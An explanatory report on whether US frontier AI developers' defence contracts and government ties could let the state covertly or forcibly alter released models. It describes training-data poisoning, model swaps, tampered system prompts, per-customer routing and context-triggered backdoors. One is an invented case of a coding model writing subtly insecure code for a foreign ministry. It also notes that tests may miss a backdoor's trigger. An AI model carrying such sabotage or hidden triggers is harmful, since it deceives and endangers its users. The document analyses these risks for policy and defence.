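# National security ties of US frontier AI developers and whether they let the state alter released models

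## What would it mean for a state to alter a released AI model?

People around the world use AI models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to write, search, analyse documents and produce software. These companies also sell to US defence and intelligence agencies, employ former officials or seat them on their boards, and let government testers examine new models before release. These ties raise the question of whether the US government could secretly change the models that the public and foreign users receive, or force the companies to change them. The answer depends first on technical facts about what in a model can be changed, who can change it, and which users would get the changed version.

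### What there is to change

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units, and so determine what text the model produces in response to its input. They come from training rather than being written by hand, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Staff first collect and clean an immense body of examples from across the internet. Pre-training then runs this material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, partly by fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and partly by rewarding outputs that people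 prefer. Developers also use this stage to teach a model what to refuse.

The remaining layers are outside the weights. A provider usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation, where the user does not see them. Separate filters block harmful requests or answers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (such as GPT-5) from the system (ChatGPT), which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A change to any part of the system can change the answers, even if the weights stay the same.

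| Layer | Who can normally change it | Once a user has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer's data staff; outsiders can plant text on the public web | Too late to affect that copy |
| Weights, including fine-tuning | Staff with access to the training systems; customers, for their own version, where the developer sells fine-tuning | Only whoever holds the copy |
| Standing instructions | The provider's staff; customers, for applications they build themselves | Only whoever runs the copy |
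| Filters, and the routing of requests between models | The provider's staff | Only whoever runs the copy |

Only the data row describes a route open to an outsider who cannot touch the company's systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there is evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. An attacker can try to exploit this by planting text in public sources. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of how adversaries might corrupt American models, call this method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably also vet this data less strictly.

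Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude tampering with the finished weights than about a swap, in which someone trains a doctored model separately and puts it in place of the real one. Developers save snapshots throughout training, so sudden damage would show up when compared with them. To defend against a swap, they propose a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file that no longer matches if the file changes. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with foreign adversaries and insiders. The developer's own government would use much the same methods, except that it might be able to make the company do the work.

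### Three forms of release

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and inspect. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. Users run them on infrastructure they control or through hosting providers, and OpenAI does not offer them in ChatGPT or through its own API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model). OpenAI gave up control over them when it published the files. Its *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that after release OpenAI can neither add safeguards against a determined attacker nor revoke access. Websites that distribute a model can take it down, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but copies elsewhere survive. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to install it.

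This protects people who hold the file themselves. Many people who use open-weight models instead rent them from a hosting company, and they have less protection than the word "open" suggests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (each endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). They recorded the probabilities returned for the next fragment of text and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Two of the hosts they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details. Many of the shifts may be innocent, because the test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

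A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, so the user sees only its answers and never has the file. The provider can alter the model at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the original, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning as possible changes. Providers offer fixed versions that they present as stable. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is some evidence that fixed versions can stay fixed. But they conclude that users have no practical way to verify this themselves, and a test from a researcher's account shows only what the provider serves to that account.

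That limitation matters because providers already treat customers differently, as a matter of routine:

- When OpenAI's automated checks flagged an account for possible misuse in cybersecurity, the company rerouted its requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to another model. At the time of OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, only an early test version of one program told users when this happened, and notices in the others were still a few days off.
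- OpenAI's Daybreak programme works in the opposite direction. Approved customers get a model that refuses less, and OpenAI applies the setting only to requests for which the customer has switched it on.
- In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models. It responded in part with safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for copying, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

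Providers may also switch models for commercial gain. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for detecting providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. This practice doesn't involve a state, but the same kind of routing could be used to give one customer a different model at a government's request.

A government variant is a version of a model that a developer builds or configures for government agencies, with different safeguards from the public version. Anthropic's Claude Gov is an example. When officials negotiate changes to a government variant, the public is affected only if the developer makes the same changes to the public version.

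### Covert and compelled modification

A covert modification is a change that someone makes for the state and hides from users, and possibly from most of the company. A compelled modification is one that the company makes because of a state order or threat, whether or not the public knows. A change made under a secret order would be both, but each can occur without the other.

A state can compel AI developers publicly. For example, a published Chinese regulation requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", as the security company CrowdStrike notes in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). A developer that trains its model to comply is acting under compulsion.

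The converse, a hidden change made without the company's consent, has a near parallel at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This is xAI's own account, and it involves no government. If an intelligence service had recruited the person responsible, however, the result would have been a covert modification without the company's consent.

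The usual terms of computer security cover only some of the ways a state could alter a model. Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A change that a government openly compels is neither secret nor unauthorised, because the company's management approves it. A model could therefore pass every integrity check and still behave as the government demanded.

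Surveillance of users and military use of a model do not by themselves modify it, though people often confuse them with modification. If an agency obtains a user's chat logs, by court order or by theft, it learns what the user typed, but the model goes on giving the same answers. Altering a coding assistant so that it sent its user's files elsewhere would count as modification, even though the purpose was surveillance. In the military case, a targeting officer and a schoolteacher can send requests to identical weights, and the officer's use does not change the teacher's answers.

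An openly announced policy change is harder to classify, because it may alter the model. If a company decides on its own to make its model refuse fewer requests and publishes that decision, the modification is neither covert nor compelled. A change made under threat is compelled, though, and the company may well leave the threat out of its announcement.

### The four questions

The same four questions apply to any tie between a developer and the government, whether it is a contract, a board seat, a testing agreement or a statute.

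Four questions help assess whether a tie between a developer and the state could let the state alter a released model. The first is whether the tie gives the state pressure, meaning the ability to make the company or someone inside it act as the state wishes. A contract the company cannot afford to lose would give the state pressure, as would a law with penalties or a hold over a single engineer. The second is whether the tie gives the state write access, meaning the ability to alter training data, weights, instructions or filters. Using a model does not give write access, and neither does testing one, however deeply, if the tester can only observe. The third is whether the altered version would reach users outside the government. The fourth is whether the change could stay secret from users, outside researchers and the company's own staff.

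The answers cannot simply be added up into a score. A state that can pressure a company does not need its own write access to the weights, because the company's engineers already have it. An agency that broke into the developer's servers would have write access without pressuring anyone. Secrecy is essential to a covert change but optional for a compelled one. A tie that gives the state plenty of pressure but produces changes only in a government variant has no reach, and a foreign user can disregard it unless those changes are later carried into the public version.

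### An invented case: the ministry's code

Suppose another country's foreign ministry uses an American coding model to maintain the software that carries its diplomatic messages. Someone in the US government wants the model to write less secure code for this ministry alone, perhaps a login check that fails in one rare situation.

If the ministry uses the hosted model under its own account, the provider knows which requests come from it. The easiest alteration would be to add a line to the standing instructions for that account. A more careful saboteur would fine-tune a second copy of the model to make the intended kind of mistake and route the ministry's requests to it. Neither method changes the weights that serve everyone else. Either would require a few people with access to the prompts or the routing, and they would leave traces in the company's logs and review systems, so exposure would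 more likely come from inside the company. The ministry sees only code, some of which would have contained bugs anyway, and outside researchers who tested the model from their own accounts would be testing the unaltered version.

Targeting the ministry is harder if it works through a contractor or reseller and the provider cannot pick out its requests. The model would then have to identify the ministry from the code itself. Banerjee and Aarne outline a similar scenario with American victims, in which a model infers from context that it is working on US government software and introduces subtle flaws. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers have deliberately trained backdoors into models.

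Now suppose the ministry downloaded an open-weight model last year and runs it on its own servers. No instruction to the developer can affect that copy. The flaw would have to be in the weights before release, so everyone who downloaded the model would have it too. To target the ministry, the saboteur would have had to know in advance of some marker, such as an internal project name, that appears in the ministry's code and almost nowhere else. The saboteur could instead put the flaw in the next version and wait for the ministry to upgrade. Breaking into the ministry's servers would also work, but that is ordinary espionage and needs no help from the developer.

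Every downloaded copy would also be lasting evidence that outsiders could test, as CrowdStrike did with the downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The company ran the model on 50 coding tasks under 121 descriptions of the client, five times each, for a total of 30,250 requests. With no description, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write less secure code for such prompts, and suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain names. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another AI model graded all of the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 responses that a person had also scored.

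The researchers found the pattern because they could run the raw weights as often as they liked and had a fair idea of which words to try. They would not have known to try the name of an internal project at a foreign ministry. The ministry knows that name and could run the same tasks with and without it. It could also record the checksum of its copy and decline to upgrade. This would keep out later changes, but the model would become outdated, and any flaw present from the start would remain.

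## What defence and intelligence work do OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do, and how much do they depend on it?

In the invented case of the foreign ministry, the provider's engineers could easily have altered the coding model. A government that wanted this would need leverage over the provider, and contracts are the obvious possible source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all sold AI to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The known sums are small compared with these companies' other revenue. But a company that falls out with the government can lose much more than the contract, as Anthropic found in 2026.

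### The $200 million agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the armed forces, made the main agreements in the summer of 2025, with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI in July. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time.

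A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it can spend much less. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported at the time that the four agreements would reach their combined $800 million only if the office exercised all its options, which was not guaranteed.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site has since obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, what later models may be able to do and the risks they might bring, and to send engineers and policy staff to crisis simulations. In return,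 the Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies".

The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Officials therefore have a regular way to tell developers what they want a model to do better. The passages The Intercept quotes do not give them the power to require those improvements. The government later added items to the purchase and redacted their descriptions, so the published documents do not show how far the work now goes.

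The armed forces also get models through intermediaries, and money spent that way may never appear under the $200 million ceilings. In its 2025 announcement, CDAO listed several of these routes, including an Army workspace that ran on software from the company Ask Sage and offered general-purpose models to the military's combatant commands. It also listed data platforms with built-in models, such as Advana and Palantir's Maven Smart System. A soldier using Maven may be using a developer's model even if the developer has no direct dealings with the soldier's unit.

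### OpenAI

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its terms of service until 2024, according to The Intercept. When the company won the Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it also announced a government business unit.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that OpenAI and the government had signed a document on 6 February 2026 accepting an expanded version of the two-year contract. The text they accepted is disputed. The version the government released includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI says this was a draft whose wording it rejected.

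A further amendment, dated 27 February, extended the work to classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help staff use the system, and these engineers can work at combatant commands and in theatres of operation. Engineers who spend months alongside a military customer will learn what it wants and may come to sympathise with it, but nothing in The Intercept's account suggests that the amendment gives officials access to OpenAI's training systems.

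ChatGPT has since spread to more of the Pentagon's own platforms. At the end of August 2026 it became available on GenAI.mil, the portal where staff use commercial models for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By September, Maven's users also had newer versions of ChatGPT.

### Anthropic

Anthropic was deeper inside classified work than its rivals, and it got there earlier. The best account is a court record, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Most of what follows comes from facts that neither side disputed:

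- US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024.
- From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the government variant, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.
- In June 2025 Claude gained the highest levels of federal cloud certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified work.
- In July 2025 Anthropic received its two-year agreement with the $200 million ceiling.
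- In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, took 18 months to grant it.

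Claude entered classified settings largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The article also links Claude to military operations, including the conflict with Iran and the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. TechSpot describes Claude as one of the few models available in classified settings, whereas Valinsky (2026), in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, reports that it was the only one on the classified network until recently.

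Anthropic then lost most of this work in a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September 2026 and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

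One part of the government was taking up Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while another was removing Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies on Mythos, which has advanced cyber abilities, and gave government partners access. According to news reports from around that time, cited by the District Court, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was starting to deploy it.

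### Google

In 2025, Google reversed its own promise not to offer AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept. In the July 2025 agreement that followed, Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use, in addition to the duties it shares with the other companies.

Google's model Gemini was on the GenAI.mil portal before ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it. After five months, the portal had more than 1.3 million users within the War Department, according to the department's press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which also announced Google's classified agreement. Earlier that week, a source had told Reuters about a classified deal with Google, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

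Google is a very large company that depends less on AI models than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so losing a defence contract would have little effect outside the division that held it. But Google also has more business that a hostile government could disrupt.

### Meta

Meta received none of the 2025 awards and does not appear in the May 2026 release, but it has sought defence work. *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported that companies from Meta to OpenAI were pursuing military contracts by November 2024, and that some leading developers had revised their internal rules or made exceptions to allow this.

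Contract lists are a poor guide to military use of Meta's models, because Meta has published the weights of its Llama models and an agency can run its own copy without paying Meta for each request. The agency can also adapt that copy without Meta's involvement, and the changes don't affect anyone else's copy. According to TechSpot, the Pentagon is interested in Nvidia's open Nemotron models partly because it can adapt them.

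Meta therefore appears to have the least direct defence income to lose. But in June 2026 the US government was reportedly urging it to share its models for review (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

### Who is on the classified networks

The May 2026 release names eight companies: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Press reports that day counted seven, without Oracle. The agreements cover networks that hold secret and top-secret material, which the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Some of the companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, are included mainly because they provide secure clouds where other companies' models can run.

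| Company | Pentagon agreement of 2025 | How the military gets its models | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June, ceiling of $200 million | GenAI.mil, Maven | Agreement in February 2026; on the May 2026 list |
| Anthropic | July, ceiling of $200 million | Formerly Maven and other partner platforms | In use from before the dispute; about 90% removed by September 2026 |
| Google | July, ceiling of $200 million | GenAI.mil | On the May 2026 list |
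| Meta | None among the CDAO awards | Open weights can run without a contract | Not on the May 2026 list |

The release gives no contract values and almost no terms. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allowed "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full text of all eight (Warren, 2026). She also questioned the choice of Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model.

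### What the contracts are worth to the companies

If the Pentagon spent a contract's full $200 million ceiling evenly over two years, the company would receive $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026), so the contract would equal at most 0.5% of it. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a May 2026 note by the software developer Simon Willison on the company's latest funding round, so the contract would equal about 1.1%. Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the share would be below 0.1%.

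These shares can shrink quickly. When OpenAI won its award in June 2025, it was reporting $10 billion in annualised revenue, and the same $100 million would have been 1% of that. Within months, growth in its sales to other customers had halved the share.

There is also reason to think the sum too low. It leaves out what Palantir and other intermediaries pay for models, what civilian agencies spend, and whatever the Pentagon added in 2026. Without published totals for the newer agreements, the best one can do is ask how large they would have to be before they mattered:

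| Government revenue per year | Share of OpenAI's $20 billion | Share of Anthropic's $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the ceiling over two years) | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| $200 million (the whole ceiling in one year) | 1% | 2.2% |
| $1 billion (hypothetical) | 5% | 11% |

Even if OpenAI earned ten times the known maximum from defence and intelligence work, 95% of its revenue would still come from elsewhere. Losing the other 5% would annoy its investors, but the company seems unlikely to risk its public product and the trust of its foreign customers to keep that revenue.

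The prospect of future money is harder to dismiss, because a company may give way over a small contract in the hope of winning a large one. The Pentagon's annual budget is roughly a trillion dollars. If it spent 1% of that on AI models, that would be $10 billion a year, half of what OpenAI was earning from all its customers in 2025. No source here predicts such spending, but last year's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget law, set aside a substantial sum for military AI and offensive cyber operations, and Valinsky describes technology companies competing for it.

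### What else the government could take away

Anthropic's experience suggests that revenue is the wrong measure of dependence. The District Court listed among the undisputed facts that the government's measures threatened to "cripple" the company. Losing a contract worth at most about 1% of revenue cannot explain that, so the damage had to come through other channels, which differ considerably in strength.

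A company needs a facility clearance to support classified projects. Anthropic waited 18 months for its clearance, which suggests that a lost one would be slow to replace. However, Republic World reported that newer AI suppliers told Reuters the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in under three months, down from 18 months or longer. Faster approval makes a clearance less serious to lose, but it also makes it easier for the military to replace a company that already has one. The clearance seems to give the government little leverage over the public model, because it affects only classified business. Anthropic also received its clearance while its contractual limits on military use were in force, so the vetting agency evidently did not require the company to remove them.

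Access to classified networks gives a company early knowledge of military needs and a head start on the next contract, as well as payment. The Pentagon appears to understand the value of giving that position to a company's competitors. Warren cites a report that defence officials hoped the May 2026 deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations about the "any lawful use" standard. Yet Anthropic had the strongest position on these networks of any developer and was prepared to lose it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal does not show that every company would refuse. OpenAI and Google accepted the "lawful operational use" standard, and no public evidence establishes whether they did so under pressure, for the business, or because they had no objection.

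**Other agencies.** A dispute with one department can put all of a developer's federal business at risk. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cut off or refused access to Claude. A developer that loses its federal business still has its private customers, who provide most of its income.

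The best evidence that the state can put real pressure on a developer comes from its power over military contractors, because this reaches the developer's private customers. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which work for the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power. A developer can manage without the Pentagon as a customer, but it needs data centres to train and run large models.

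A federal judge in California had blocked the ban by the end of April, and in August the court ruled that it went beyond what the law allows. A narrower exclusion under a different statute still stands. An appeals court upheld it on 25 September, but contractors need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

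The narrower rule can still drive customers away, because a company with some government work may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to keep it out of particular contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns of legal risk and operational disruption for contractors who rely on Anthropic's models. The threat of losing these customers is probably the most credible pressure the government still has apart from its own contracts, although it works slowly and in public.

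**Exports and data centres.** The federal government licenses exports of advanced chips, which matters to developers that want computing capacity abroad. Some data centres also need federal permits or federal land. Officials could in theory delay either one quietly, and a company racing its rivals for computing power might concede a lot to avoid a delay. These powers did not feature in the clearest known test, the threats against Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026 threatened exclusion or, alternatively, compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. Trump's post threatened "major civil and criminal consequences". Without a case in which officials used export or data-centre approvals to obtain a change in a model, this kind of pressure remains plausible but undemonstrated.

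### Dependence in the other direction

The Pentagon has also depended on the developers. Michael said in September 2026 that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever one thought of the dispute. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". After the removal order, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The difference was partly due to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so the comparison is weaker evidence of Claude's own capabilities.

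Anthropic had some bargaining power because officials wanted its model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Discussions about Mythos continued through April. Both the email and the discussions suggest that the government could not simply dictate terms.

The Pentagon is now trying to end its dependence on a single supplier by keeping several. Michael claims that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than both, but he is a party to the dispute, so his claim is weak evidence. Even if he is wrong, the Pentagon has gained bargaining power because OpenAI, Google and xAI are all available on classified networks. It can drop any one of them with less disruption than dropping Anthropic would have caused in February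 2026. Each company therefore has less room to refuse a demand and keep its government work, though each could still refuse and rely on its other customers.

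## Do agencies get the same models as the public, and who can change them?

A developer's concession to the Pentagon affects the public only if it changes the models the public uses. Some agencies have used the ordinary commercial version, others use a government variant, and an agency that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it as it likes. Developers also vary widely in how much control they keep after delivery. Anthropic cannot change Claude Gov once the Pentagon has it, whereas OpenAI says it still runs the safeguards around its models on classified networks.

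### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

The best evidence about a government variant comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In her order of 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three protections on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, Anthropic's dedicated models for national security users, has only some of these protections.

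Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that led to the dispute. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model.

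According to the court record, an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a Pentagon software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later cited the comment as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but he did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object.

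Lin's order gives less detail about the weights. She did not have to decide how much Claude Gov's training differs from commercial Claude's, or at what stage the two separate. Both affect whether a change could spread from one model to the other.

Not every agency gets the variant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The order does not describe the technical fix. A setting applied only to the CDC would probably have been enough, without changing Claude for other customers.

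Claude had a limited role on classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and wasn't connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

### How a new version reaches the Pentagon

The Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic relied on a four-page memo Michael wrote on 2 March 2026. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He did not explain how Anthropic would do this. Anthropic responded with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Lin accepted their account of the technology because the government offered no evidence against it.

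According to the declarations, a Claude model on a Pentagon system is static. It does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Nor can the company patch it as it would ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to replace it entirely:

1. Anthropic trains a new model and supplies it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
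2. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the model's security and evaluate its answers to prompts that imitate real tasks. They compare its behaviour with set baselines and with human responses.
3. Anthropic responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, but does not run or supervise the evaluation.
4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the new model and when to put it into use.

Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the account is more credible because the government has backed away from its earlier claim. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington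 that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The remaining fear was that Anthropic might poison a future version. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised the related worry that the model was unpredictable even without a kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That court ruled for the government in September, finding it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain. Lin had considered the risk hypothetical. She noted that many defence software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it. The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic technology it already had for malicious intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit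 had found any.

Lin's reliance on testing deserves some caution. The government gave her no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw, but that does not show the tests would catch one. Prompts that imitate normal military work might never contain the trigger for a well-made backdoor.

Still, the Pentagon has protections that most users of hosted models lack. Its copy stays the same until it accepts a replacement, which it can test first and install on a date it chooses. The foreign ministry in the invented case has none of these protections if it rents its coding model through an ordinary account. It faces the same danger Michael described, that a supplier alters the model before delivery, except that this supplier might be acting for Washington.

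Officials test Claude Gov, comment on it and make requests, but Anthropic's staff train it. Nothing in Lin's findings indicates that the Pentagon can access Anthropic's training systems. The Pentagon or a contractor may be able to change the instructions given to its own copy, but that would not affect anyone else's.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (published 28 February 2026, updated 2 March), which explains its deal for classified networks and quotes parts of the contract. Under the deal, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers aboard a drone. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (filters that sort requests or answers by risk) that it can update while the system is in use. It says it retains "full discretion" over the stack and will not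 supply models without safety training.

The engineers OpenAI places with the military hold security clearances. Cleared safety and alignment researchers are also "in the loop", and OpenAI expects them to help improve the systems over time. The March update added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services under this deal, and that any work for them would need a new agreement.

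All of this is OpenAI's account, and the contract clauses it quotes support only part of it. They allow use for "all lawful purposes", with limits on autonomous weapons, surveillance of Americans and domestic law enforcement, but they don't mention the safety stack, the cloud-only rule or the cleared staff. The two clauses OpenAI added in March concern domestic surveillance, and OpenAI reports the promise about the NSA only as something the Pentagon "affirmed". The missing terms may well be elsewhere in the contract, but OpenAI's announcement contains only excerpts, and Senator Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the full text in May.

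OpenAI also claims that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards for national security work. The disputed request for "minimal refusal rates" complicates that claim. Even if the wording comes only from a rejected draft, it shows that someone in the government wanted a model that refused less, but not that anyone asked for a change to public ChatGPT.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company has more power over the Pentagon's system than Anthropic had. A supplier that runs and updates filters could block an operation by changing one, which is close to the power Michael accused Anthropic of having. The Pentagon may have approval steps that OpenAI does not mention. But its willingness to sign suggests that it will accept a supplier's continuing control when it trusts the supplier. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also made trust the main issue at the May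 hearing.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which arrangement is safer, though as rivals neither is a neutral judge. OpenAI argues that other developers have weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, which fits Lin's description of Claude Gov fairly well. In an internal memo leaked to The Information, a technology news site, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

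### Google's reported duty to adjust its filters

The evidence on Google is weaker. In late April 2026 the company amended its Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. 9to5Google quoted a clause under which Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". The reported terms give Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, though they include language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

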